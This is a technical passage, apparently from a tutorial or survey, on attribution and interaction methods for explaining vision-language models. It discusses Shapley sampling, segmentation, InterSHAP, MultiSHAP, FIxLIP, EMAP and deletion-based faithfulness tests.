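Repeating the calculation with other random seeds would not reveal the mistake. If the errors are independent, the share would vary by only about two percentage points between seeds, so an analyst could report 61% with a narrow interval. *MM-SHAP* claims that sampling more combinations makes little difference to averages over a dataset because the errors average out. That holds for signed scores, but taking absolute values pushes every example in the same direction. The distortion is smaller when the numbers of words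 and patches are similar, because the errors then inflate both the text and image totals and pull the share toward 50%.

Sampling error falls slowly as the number of samples grows. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) gives the variance of a sampled Shapley value as $\sigma_1^2/m$, where $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of a single sample and $m$ is the number of samples. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many samples. In the example, 25 times as many samples would reduce the standard deviation to 0.002 and the image's share to about 24%.

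An analyst who has run several seeds should average each patch's signed scores across them before taking absolute values. If the image's share keeps falling as the number of samples grows, some of the earlier share was random error. If the question is about the image as a whole, the analyst can more simply treat the photograph and the prompt as two units, as in the tennis-racket example, because four runs then give the exact Shapley values.

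Those values are exact only if the model always gives the same output for the same input. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) added random noise to the measured outputs and compared several estimators. On a dataset small enough to measure every combination, the noise alone determined the error. With a VLM, such noise can come from random sampling of the answer's words.

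### Size and shape of the segments

A heatmap has one score for each segment, so its appearance depends on how the photograph is divided. Suppose covering a whole racket lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.40, but the model can still recognize the racket from any three-quarters of it. If the racket lies in one segment, occlusion gives that segment a score of 0.40. If a grid divides the racket equally among four cells, covering one cell at a time barely changes the probability, and the racket hardly shows on the heatmap.

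Shapley values avoid this problem because they also cover several cells together, but they divide the credit among those cells. A racket that scores 0.40 as one bright segment becomes four paler segments with 0.10 each, and a large background segment with 0.15 would look more important than any of them. Adding up the signed scores over the racket before comparing it with the background prevents this misreading.

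Segments can also be too large. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that LIME's superpixels sometimes contain parts of different objects, so the map can't show which one mattered. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues ran LIME on biological images with four superpixel algorithms. The regions that LIME selected varied strongly with the algorithm. Those from Compact-Watershed best matched the areas people had marked, and those from Quick-Shift, LIME's usual algorithm, matched them worst, though such a match measures only plausibility.

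The choice remains open for current VLMs. Captum's Gemma 4 tutorial recommends the SAM-2 segments over the grid because they are easier to interpret, and suggests trying finer and coarser versions of both. Outlines that match objects make a heatmap easier to read, but they don't show that the model divides the scene the same way.

An analyst who masks whole objects must also decide how to cover them. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, compares three masks. One follows the object's exact outline, another covers the whole box around it, and the third covers the box but leaves neighboring objects visible. PixelSHAP covers objects one at a time and in sampled combinations, measures how similar the VLM's new answers are to the original, and uses these similarities to calculate a Shapley value for each object.

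To test the method, Goldshmidt had GPT-4o write a question about one object in each photograph. The table shows how often PixelSHAP gave that object the highest score.

| Model | Exact outline | Whole box | Box without neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |

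Always choosing the most central object would have been right 37.5% of the time. Goldshmidt attributes the lower scores to exact outlines, which leave a silhouette, and to whole boxes, which hide parts of neighboring objects. How much a mask changed the answers was a poor guide to its quality. Covering the whole box changed the answers most for all four models but found the target least often for three of them.

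These percentages measure how often PixelSHAP found the object the question was about, which may not be the object that led to the answer. If LLaVA answered a question about a racket based on the player's pose, a faithful explanation would highlight the player and count as a failure. Goldshmidt takes the higher scores of GPT-4o and Gemini as a sign that better models attend more precisely to the relevant objects. That is possible, but the test can't distinguish a model that relied on other objects from an explanation that highlighted the wrong ones.

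### Sampling error and disagreement between schemes

Two heatmaps of the same answer can differ because the software sampled different combinations, or because the analyst used different baselines or segments. Sampling more combinations reduces only the first kind of difference. In the tennis-racket example, the analyst measured all four combinations, so there is no sampling error, but the text's credit is 0.35 with one baseline and 0.05 with the other.

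An interval calculated from repeated seeds therefore covers only sampling error. Averaging over baselines doesn't solve the problem either. The average of 0.35 and 0.05 is 0.20, which would suggest that text and image contributed equally, although neither baseline gave that result.

Some conclusions hold up better than others when the scheme changes. An analyst can have good evidence that one answer depended on the text more than another did without having a reliable percentage for either, as in the comparison of six removal methods by Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues.

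Baselines also matter for interventions inside a model. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced the outputs that Qwen2.5-VL-3B computes for image tokens in its attention and feed-forward layers. Zeros and random noise did more immediate damage than average values, particularly on ScienceQA, a set of science questions. All the methods remove the details of the particular photograph, so some of the damage from zeros and noise probably comes from the unusual replacement values.

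Explanations can also change when the analyst's scheme stays the same. Babadi and Karimipour (2026) show in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* that someone can manipulate the explanation maps of CLIP models without changing the prediction.

### What to report

Analysts should report results for several baselines, segmentations and seeds, with a separate interval for each combination of baseline and segmentation. Here is how this might look for the tennis racket, with invented numbers based on ten seeds.

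| Absent image replaced by | Segments | Text's share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16 squares | 85% | 82–88% |
| Black | Objects | 79% | 75–83% |
| Court without a racket | 16 squares | 20% | 16–24% |
| Court without a racket | Objects | 14% | 11–17% |

Changing the seeds moves the share by a few percentage points, changing the segments by six, and changing the baseline by 65, so no single percentage describes this answer. The analyst can still report that the image's share was much larger with a court as the baseline than with a black picture, and give the probability of "yes" for each baseline. That claim is narrower than "the model relied on the text", but it holds for both segmentations.

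For a heatmap, the analyst can mark the regions that rank near the top in every version and leave the others unranked. A region whose interval includes zero should not appear as evidence. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) similarly scores each feature in tabular data by the cautious end of its interval, which lowered the importance of uninformative features with many different values. The paper doesn't show that the same intervals work for VLMs, but ranking by the cautious end is easy to apply to them.

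Testing three baselines, two segmentations and five seeds produces 30 maps. With 26 units and 53 sampled combinations per map, explaining a single answer takes 1,590 runs of the model. If that is too many, it is usually better to cut seeds than baselines, provided that a trial on a few examples shows the sampling error is small. The report should also include the exact prompt, the output measured, the number of samples and whether the scores were added with or without their signs. Publishing the recorded outputs for all the altered inputs lets others add up the scores differently without rerunning the model.

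## Separating joint effects of image and text

Separate scores for an image and a text do not show how the two interact. A VLM may need both to reach its answer, or either one may be enough, and the scores can be identical in the two cases.

### The joint term

The earlier question "Is Ana holding a racket?" is paired here with the caption "Ana is the player in red" and a photograph of two players. Answering it requires both the caption and the photograph. The cells give the probability of "yes".

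| | Photograph masked | Photograph shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Caption masked** | 0 | 0 |
| **Caption shown** | 0 | 1 |

When the caption is "Ana raises her racket" and the photograph shows a lone player with a racket, either is enough.

| | Photograph masked | Photograph shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Caption masked** | 0 | 1 |
| **Caption shown** | 1 | 1 |

As before, every Shapley value is 0.5 in both tables, but a different combination of the same four numbers tells the tables apart:

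$$J=v(\text{both})-v(\text{image})-v(\text{text})+v(\text{neither})$$

$J$ is the caption's effect when the photograph is visible minus its effect when the photograph is masked. In the first table, the caption adds 1 with the photograph and nothing without it, so $J=1-0-0+0=+1$. In the second, it adds nothing with the photograph and 1 without it, so $J=1-1-1+0=-1$. If the caption adds the same amount either way, $J$ is zero and the effects of the caption and the photograph add up.

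A positive $J$ is usually called synergy and a negative one redundancy, but the sign depends on which answer the analyst measures. The probability of "no" is 1 minus the probability of "yes", so its $J$ has the opposite sign. In the first table, hiding either the caption or the photograph is enough to produce a "no", and the synergy for "yes" becomes redundancy for "no". A negative $J$ can also mean that image and text conflict, so the analyst should look at all four values as well as $J$.

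### The interaction index

With many patches and words, the joint effect of one patch and one word can depend on what else is visible. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, averages the joint term over every selection $S$ of the other units. For patch $i$ and word $j$ among $n$ units it is

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

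If the photograph and the caption are the only two units, the index equals $J$ because there are no other units to average over. Some papers divide the index by two, so that each unit gets half.

The exact calculation requires running the model on every combination of units. Even 49 patches and ten words have about $6\times10^{17}$ combinations. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026), which builds a test of explanations on the same joint term, concludes that the exact calculation is infeasible for current VLMs. Existing methods therefore either treat each modality as a single unit or sample the combinations.

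### InterSHAP

InterSHAP, by Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, treats each modality as one unit, so an image and a text need only four runs. It divides the output into the effect of the image alone, the effect of the text alone and the joint term, and reports the joint term's share:

$$\text{InterSHAP}=\frac{|J|}{|v(\text{image})-v(\text{neither})|+|v(\text{text})-v(\text{neither})|+|J|}$$

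The first of Ana's tables gives 1/(0+0+1), or 100%, and the second gives 1/(1+1+1), or 33%. Wenderoth and colleagues found similar values when they trained small networks on artificial data. InterSHAP was 98.0% when the label depended on a combination of the two inputs, 0.2% when one input contained all the information and 38.6% when both contained the same information. It was 57.8% when the inputs contained no information about the label, because the method measures how the network uses its inputs, whether or not that helps it predict the label.

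The formula drops the sign of $J$, so it counts redundancy as interaction. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0 with neither input, 1/3 with either one alone and 1 with both also scores 33%, though here the image and text reinforce each other.

For a whole dataset, InterSHAP averages the signed effects over all examples before taking absolute values, so opposite interactions cancel. If half the examples were like Ana's first table and half like the second, the score would be 0%, even though every answer involved a strong interaction. A second version averages each example's interaction share and would give 67%.

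A dataset can also have a low score even if the joint effect is large for one class. When Wenderoth and colleagues trained networks to identify blood-forming cells from RNA and protein measurements, InterSHAP was between 0.4% and 1.9%. But for the rarest cell type (97 of 7,132 cells), the network's average probability rose by 0.52 from its baseline, and the joint effect accounted for 0.45 of that.

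Scores for image-text models have also been low. *InfMasking* (2026) tests a training method meant to make models combine their inputs more, using MUTE and MAMI, two collections of hateful or misogynous memes. InterSHAP rose from 0.25% to 8.91% on MUTE and from 3.81% to 6.73% on MAMI. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) has a similar aim and reports a rise from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a set of video clips labelled for humor. The paper presents this as strong evidence of richer complementary interactions, but greater redundancy would also raise the score. The average signed joint term would help show which had increased.

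### Pairing words with parts of the picture

InterSHAP cannot show which word combined with which part of a picture. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) estimates the interaction index for every pair of an image patch and a text token, replacing hidden patches with zeros and hidden words with a mask token, and produces one heatmap per word. For a photograph of a baby with a banana, CLIP's matching score showed positive interactions around the banana when the caption mentioned a banana, and negative ones when a false caption mentioned a watermelon.

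Wang and Wang call positive interactions synergy and negative ones suppression, and find that either can occur with a right or a wrong answer. When a model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?", the interactions were mostly negative, which they interpret as the model filtering out misleading evidence from the white dog. When the same model answered "orange" for the color of a white bottle top, the interactions were mostly positive and centered on colorful objects lower in the refrigerator. One could test the bottle-top explanation by removing those objects and asking again. The dog explanation is harder to check because a negative value could also reflect redundancy.

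MultiSHAP also reports the share of the total interaction that is positive, which averaged between 0.515 and 0.558 on four datasets. Random error alone would give a share of about 0.5, so these averages are weak evidence of synergy. Wang and Wang also report higher shares for genetic syndromes with more distinctive faces, but they compare only three syndromes.

The number of runs grows with the product of the numbers of samples, patches and words. For 128 samples, 49 patches and ten words, this product is 62,720. On a laptop, an explanation for a small VLM from 2021 took 17.5 seconds using 32 samples and 70 seconds using 128.

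FIxLIP, by Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, works much like LIME with extra terms for pairs. It approximates the matching score of an input in which only the units in $M$ are visible as

$$\hat v(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

and chooses the numbers $e$ that best fit the scores of many randomly masked inputs. The $e_{ij}$ include pairs of two words and pairs of two patches. Each unit stays visible with probability $p$, so the analyst can keep the inputs closer to ordinary ones by setting $p$ to 0.7 instead of 0.5. That setting produced more accurate rankings when less than half the input was missing, while $p=0.3$ did better when more than half was missing.

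In one of FIxLIP's examples, the strongest interaction for a matching caption was between the text fragment "doll" and a patch of the photograph showing the word "dollar". Separate image and text maps could have highlighted both without showing that they interacted.

Baniecki and colleagues also joined four photographs into one picture and wrote a text naming the objects in them. They scored how much of each explanation linked words to the right photographs. Shapley values scored 0.37 and FIxLIP with $p=0.7$ scored 0.85. When the text named only one object, the gap was much smaller, at 0.70 against 0.83. Part of the gap arises because Shapley values give each word or patch a single score, which cannot show which words belong with which patches. The test also assumes that CLIP matched the words to the objects a person would choose.

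FIxLIP fits its numbers to about two million matching scores, which is feasible only because CLIP encodes images and texts separately. For example, 2,048 masked images and 1,024 masked texts need 3,072 encoder runs but give 2,097,152 combinations, and comparing two finished encodings takes almost no time. A VLM that reads image and text in one sequence must process each combination from the start. Ky and colleagues left MultiSHAP and FIxLIP out of their own comparison because of the computation they require on such models. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) uses planted shortcuts to examine how well interaction methods reveal a model's actual reasons.

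### Removing the interactions and measuring performance

EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive function projection, starts from performance. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, replace a model's outputs with the closest ones that a sum of a text-only function and an image-only function could produce, and then measure how much performance survives. For $N$ examples, with text $t_i$ and image $v_i$, the replacement is

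$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(t_j,v_k)$$

The first term is the average output for the text over all the images, the second is the average for the image over all the texts, and the third is the overall average. Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of this kind is closer to the model in squared error over all $N^2$ pairings.

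They give an example with three pairs and a classifier that outputs a logit, where a positive value means "yes".

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text 1** | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| **Text 2** | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| **Text 3** | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The average for text 1 is −0.4, the average for image 1 is 0.2 and the overall average is 0.6, so the first pair's output changes from −1.3 to −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The other two outputs change from 3.0 to 2.1 and from 0.7 to 0.5. All three keep their sign, so the classifier's accuracy would not change even though the interactions affected every output.

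When Hessel and Lee removed the interactions between image and text, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, a set of questions balanced to make guessing without the image harder. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4%. On GQA, another balanced set, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 41.0%.

The results were very different for seven tasks based on social media posts, such as predicting a tweet's sentiment or a Reddit post's popularity. In six of them, removing the interactions between image and text from the best model that could use them lowered its score by at most 0.2 points. On one sentiment task, that model scored 4.8 points higher than a simple additive model, and it still scored 4.6 points higher without its interactions. A more complex model can therefore do better for reasons other than interactions between image and text.

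However, a model can combine image and text without EMAP detecting it. Applied to Ana's first table, the formula gives 0.75 when both parts are visible, 0.25 when only one is and −0.25 when neither is. For the second table, it gives 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, every answer in both tables is still right, so EMAP would show no loss of accuracy, even though $J$ is +1 in one and −1 in the other. Hessel and Lee point out that additive functions can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules for one yes-or-no feature in the text and one in the image. The exceptions are "exactly one of the two" and its opposite. They also tried over five million random rules with three features on each side, and additive functions could not reproduce any of them perfectly.

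EMAP needs $N^2$ model runs for $N$ examples, or 250,000 for 500. It uses real texts and images, without black patches or mask tokens, but most of the pairs are mismatched. A question about a flower, for example, may be meaningless next to a photograph of a train.

DIME, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same idea to a single answer and shows which parts of the input were involved. It divides the model's output into an additive part and a joint part, then runs LIME on each. *MultiViz* (2022), a set of tools for visualizing multimodal models, defines the joint part as the difference between the model's output and the additive output that EMAP calculates. The user gets one map of the regions that mattered on their own and another of the regions that mattered in combination with the text. Unlike MultiSHAP, DIME doesn't link particular regions to particular words. It also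 requires many model runs because each altered image must be paired with the actual text and with every sampled text. For 1,000 altered images and 100 sampled texts, the model must run 101,000 times. Like LIME, DIME also depends on segments and baseline colors.

### Whether separate explanations mislead

Agarwal argues that researchers should stop explaining multimodal models with methods designed for one kind of input, because such explanations systematically misrepresent how the inputs influence each other. In one of his examples, a speaker says positive words in a sarcastic tone, and the model classifies the sentiment as negative. A map of the transcript would highlight the positive words and suggest a positive classification. The objection is sound here, because the tone reverses the effect of the words, and separate scores for words and tone can't represent that.

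In Agarwal's pneumonia example, by contrast, the model relies on the word "cough" and ignores the X-ray. The X-ray's effect and the joint term are therefore both zero, so there is no interaction to miss. A heatmap can still highlight the lungs if the software scales it to its own maximum, which makes even negligible effects look bright. Putting the scores for the X-ray and the notes on one scale would reveal the problem without an interaction method.

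Separate maps are also adequate if the output is a sum, $f(\text{text},\text{image})=f_T(\text{text})+f_I(\text{image})$. Covering a patch then changes only $f_I$, by the same amount whatever the text is. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) found that the output was close to such a sum in four models that predict the survival of patients with brain tumors from tissue images and gene activity. Interactions accounted for only 3.0 to 4.8% of the output, even in a model designed to multiply the two kinds of input. They conclude that separate explanations remain valid for models like these.

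The formula printed in Swift and colleagues' paper uses Shapley values as the separate effects, even though Shapley values already include the joint effect. For small interactions, this gives about half the percentage that InterSHAP's original definition would, though their figures would be low even if doubled. They also measured interactions only after separately trained encoders had processed each input, and they acknowledge that training everything together might produce more interaction.

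Agarwal's position is therefore too broad for tasks like survival prediction or the social media posts that Hessel and Lee studied. It is much stronger for questions about images, where the text determines which part of the picture matters. If a photograph shows a racket and an umbrella, the map for "What is in her left hand?" should differ from the map for "What is in her right hand?"

An analyst can check which situation applies by making the image map twice, once with the original text and once with different text. If the maps agree, that change of text didn't alter the image's effects. Agarwal proposes a similar criterion, which measures how removing one modality changes the explanation for the other. The analyst should run the check on the specific answer under study, since the results for rare blood cells show that an average can miss cases that depend on interactions.

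### Masking errors in the joint term

Interaction methods are more exposed to masking artifacts than ordinary attribution methods are. When the units are a whole image and a whole text, three of the four values in $J$ come from altered inputs. When the units are a single patch and a single word, all four values usually do, because other patches and words are hidden as well.

Suppose a black photograph makes a VLM comment on the missing picture, but only when there is a question to answer. This lowers $v(\text{text})$ and leaves $v(\text{neither})$ unchanged, so $J$ rises by the same amount that $v(\text{text})$ falls, and the artifact looks like synergy. Each Shapley value would change by only half as much. In the tennis-racket example, $J$ is 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.80 + 0.50 = 0.10 with a masked photograph and 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 with a court as the baseline. Changing the baseline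 shifts 0.30 of credit from text to image but raises $J$ by 0.60.

Random errors are also larger in $J$ than in a Shapley value. If each of the four values has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the resulting error has standard deviation $\sigma$ in a Shapley value and $2\sigma$ in $J$.

Swift and colleagues measured how the baseline affects the InterSHAP score of one of their models. The score was 3.03% when they replaced a missing input with the dataset's average, 3.51% when they used another patient's data, and 12.13% when they used zeros. They attribute the increase to inputs unlike the real data and warn that high interaction scores in other work may have the same cause. MultiSHAP also replaces hidden patches with zeros, but in the image rather than in an encoder's output, so the size of the error could be quite different.

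### Probability or log-odds

The joint term also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a model starts at even odds, and the image and the text each independently multiply the odds of "yes" by four. The odds are then 1 with neither input, 4 with either one alone, and 16 with both.

| Parts present | Probability of "yes" | Log-odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0 |
| Image only | 0.80 | 1.39 |
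| Text only | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Both | 0.94 | 2.77 |
| **Joint term** | **−0.16** | **0** |

In log-odds the effects add up exactly. In probability they appear redundant, because the first piece of evidence has already brought the probability close to 1. If the same model started with odds of 1 to 16, the probabilities would be 0.06, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50, and the joint term of +0.16 would make the same two pieces of evidence look synergistic.

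Published scores are hard to compare because methods measure different model outputs. InterSHAP's original version uses class probabilities, while MultiSHAP uses logits for questions about images and EMAP uses logits throughout. Swift and colleagues measured the logarithm of a patient's risk because converting it to the risk itself would have turned sums into products and created interactions that the network had not learned.

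An analyst can use log-odds to test whether a model treats image and text as independent evidence, and probabilities to measure how much the two together changed the chance of an answer. Log-odds become unstable when a probability is very close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change in the output can dominate the joint term. If $J$ has the same sign on both scales and with several baselines, the analyst can describe the image and text as synergistic or redundant for that answer. Otherwise, it is safer to report the four values without a label.

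## Testing an explanation by deleting what it ranks highest

If a heatmap is faithful, removing the parts of the input it ranks highest should change the model's output more than removing the parts it ranks lowest. Deletion tests check whether this happens. They don't require a judgment about which parts the model should have used, but they rely on altered inputs, as do many of the explanations they test.

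### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests together with RISE. In the deletion test, the software removes parts of an image step by step, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the probability of the original answer after each step. In the insertion test, it starts with everything removed and restores the parts in the same order. Each test produces a curve, which the analyst summarizes by the area under it. If $S_k$ contains the top-ranked share $k$ of the image $x$, the areas are

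$$A_{\text{del}}=\int_0^1 f(x\setminus S_k)\,dk \qquad A_{\text{ins}}=\int_0^1 f(S_k)\,dk$$

A good heatmap has a small deletion area, because the probability falls early, and a large insertion area, because it recovers early.

Suppose a photograph has four segments of equal size, and a heatmap for "Is there a tennis racket?" ranks them in the order racket, player, court, sky. The probabilities of "yes" below are invented.

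| Share of the image deleted or restored | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.90 |

With straight lines between the points, the deletion area is 0.36 and the insertion area is 0.76. A heatmap with the opposite order would get 0.76 for deletion and 0.36 for insertion.

Researchers who work with text often test a selected set of words, called a rationale, instead of a complete ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of text tasks with rationales marked by people, use two measures for this. For a rationale $r$, they are

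$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls without the rationale, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only the rationale remains. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that a faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If the racket segment is the rationale, its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Some papers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better, which makes published values easy to misread.

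### When the test repeats the measurement

A deletion test can be circular. Suppose an analyst makes a heatmap by occlusion with black squares. A square on an empty patch of court lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.30, the largest drop for any square, but only because its sharp edges disrupt the model. That patch therefore ranks first. A deletion test with black squares then covers the same patch first and produces the same 0.30 drop. The heatmap passes because the test repeats the measurement that produced it, so missingness bias can be mistaken for faithfulness.

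RISE can have this problem because it darkens pixels to make its heatmaps, and its deletion test also sets pixels to a constant value. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred a constant to blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They describe the test's aim as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But an artifact that fools the classifier also lowers the deletion area, so a low area doesn't show that the heatmap found what the model used. Their insertion test is a partial check because it starts from a blurred image.

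The simplest remedy is to test the heatmap with a different baseline from the one that produced it, but the choice of test baseline still matters a great deal. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested heatmaps made from the model's gradients and internal values, without masking. The table gives the deletion areas for some of these methods, where lower is better.

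| Heatmap | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The "black" used here is far darker than anything in the test scans. With this baseline, the best heatmap beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With blocked attention, the best heatmaps beat random by 0.176. Black patches apparently disrupted the model wherever they were, so the order of removal hardly mattered.

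Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the methods depends on the baseline. The evidence for this is weak for the two best methods, which differ by at most 0.010 and have overlapping confidence intervals. The model was also right only 57% of the time on 116 test scans. The baseline also changes the gap between the methods and random, and this effect is much larger and harder to dismiss.

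### Random maps and equal areas

A deletion area means little without a comparison, because a fragile model produces small areas for every heatmap. The usual comparison is with a random deletion order. But a good heatmap can score worse than a random order, because scattered holes disrupt some models more than a single large hole does, as in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments. A fairer control is to delete a region with the same size and shape as the heatmap's highest-ranked region, but elsewhere in the photograph.

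The size of the marked area matters most when a test keeps whatever the explanation marks as important. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, a deliberately wrong method called Fake-CAM can outperform leading methods on existing measures. Fake-CAM marks almost the whole image as important, so keeping only the marked part leaves the image almost unchanged.

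Tests on text can have the same flaw. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. As an invented example, suppose one method scores four words 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, and another scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Both rank the words in the same order, but the test keeps an average of 1.64 words for the first method and 2.4 for the second. The second method will usually score higher on sufficiency just because the model receives more of the text.

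Huang and Chan's correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average of the $m$ scores reaches a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

In the example, a target of 0.41 requires squaring the second method's scores, which makes them identical to the first method's. The correction equalizes the amount of retained text but doesn't make the altered text more natural. The test removes a word by setting its vector to zero, which was one of the more disruptive replacements in the experiments by Hase and colleagues.

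### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a more compute-intensive remedy called ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain. The analyst deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on such images, a loss of accuracy is more likely to come from missing information than from the unfamiliar appearance of the altered images. The procedure requires training five models for each method and each amount of removal, so comparing eight methods at five levels would take 200 training runs, which is infeasible for most VLMs.

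ROAR also tests a new model rather than the one being explained. If the original model relied on the racket to recognize tennis, a new model trained without rackets may learn to recognize it from the court. Its accuracy would stay high, even though the heatmap was right about the original model. The paper notes that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

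This makes a common ROAR result hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For three methods, including Integrated Gradients, the retrained models kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. The methods may have ranked useless pixels highest, but Integrated Gradients also tends to highlight scattered pixels, and a retrained model can recover much of the missing information from the pixels around them.

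Deleting what a smooth heatmap ranks highest removes whole areas, which leaves fewer neighbors to draw on. In the same experiment, smoothing one method's heatmaps was enough to bring its result level with the best methods. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, explain that such an improvement is suspicious because blurring a heatmap without using the model or the data can't add information about the model. Yet such processing often improved ROAR scores, and blurrier heatmaps did better on all three image datasets they tested.

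The holes can also reveal the correct label. The software usually makes each training image's heatmap for its correct label, so the hole in a picture of a racket may be racket-shaped. A retrained model can learn to recognize that shape, which keeps accuracy high and makes a precise heatmap score poorly. ROAD, or Remove and Debias, which Yao Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the outline harder to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors and a little noise. It also skips the retraining, so it needs much less computation and tests the original model. But filling a large region this way produces a smooth blur, which may also be unlike the images the model was trained on, and Song and colleagues found that ROAD also favors blurry heatmaps. The 2025 survey reports that ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion often rank the same explanation methods differently.

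### Models trained to accept masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, prepare the language model RoBERTa for deletion tests while fine-tuning it for a task. They leave half of each batch of examples intact and mask anywhere from none to all of the words in each of the others. Across 16 text classification datasets, the resulting models were on average as accurate on complete texts as ordinary ones. A statistical test on their internal values showed little sign that masked texts were out-of-distribution, except in a few datasets when every word was masked.

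One way to test an explanation is to mask the tenth of the words that it ranks highest, recalculate the explanation for the remaining words, and then mask the next tenth. Recalculating helps with redundancy, because a word may become important only after another word with the same information is masked. The score is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for masking guided by the explanation, as a percentage. On one of two datasets in the main results, explanations made by removing one word at a time scored 51.6%, while Integrated Gradients scored 31.8%. On the other dataset, the two methods scored almost the same, at 40.2% and 40.3%.

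Madsen and colleagues conclude that explanations made by masking are the most faithful, because these models can handle masks. The near tie on the second dataset weakens that conclusion. Some circularity also remains, because the method with the highest score on both datasets (56.4 and 41.1) searches for the masking order that does the most damage, which is what the test measures. That method reached 187% on a relative scale where 100% was supposed to be the theoretical best. This can happen because masking the words that support the correct label can leave mainly words that support the opposite one, so accuracy falls below its level with everything masked.

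The test applies only to the specially trained model, so the approach suits only an organization that can deploy that model. Madsen and colleagues tested only models that had learned to fill in masks during their original training. They suggest that generative models could also learn a mask token, or that a prompt could explain that some words have been redacted, but they leave both ideas to future work.

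### Flat curves in VLMs

Current tests of VLM explanations generally delete parts of the input without retraining the model. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs image regions in up to 20 steps and re-encodes the whole image each time, so other visual tokens can't retain sharp details of a deleted region. One version of the test changes only the image, while the other deletes image and question tokens together. Both keep the generated answer fixed and rank tokens by the absolute value of their scores. This ranking can count against a correct explanation, because if a region had made the answer less likely, deleting it early would raise the deletion curve.

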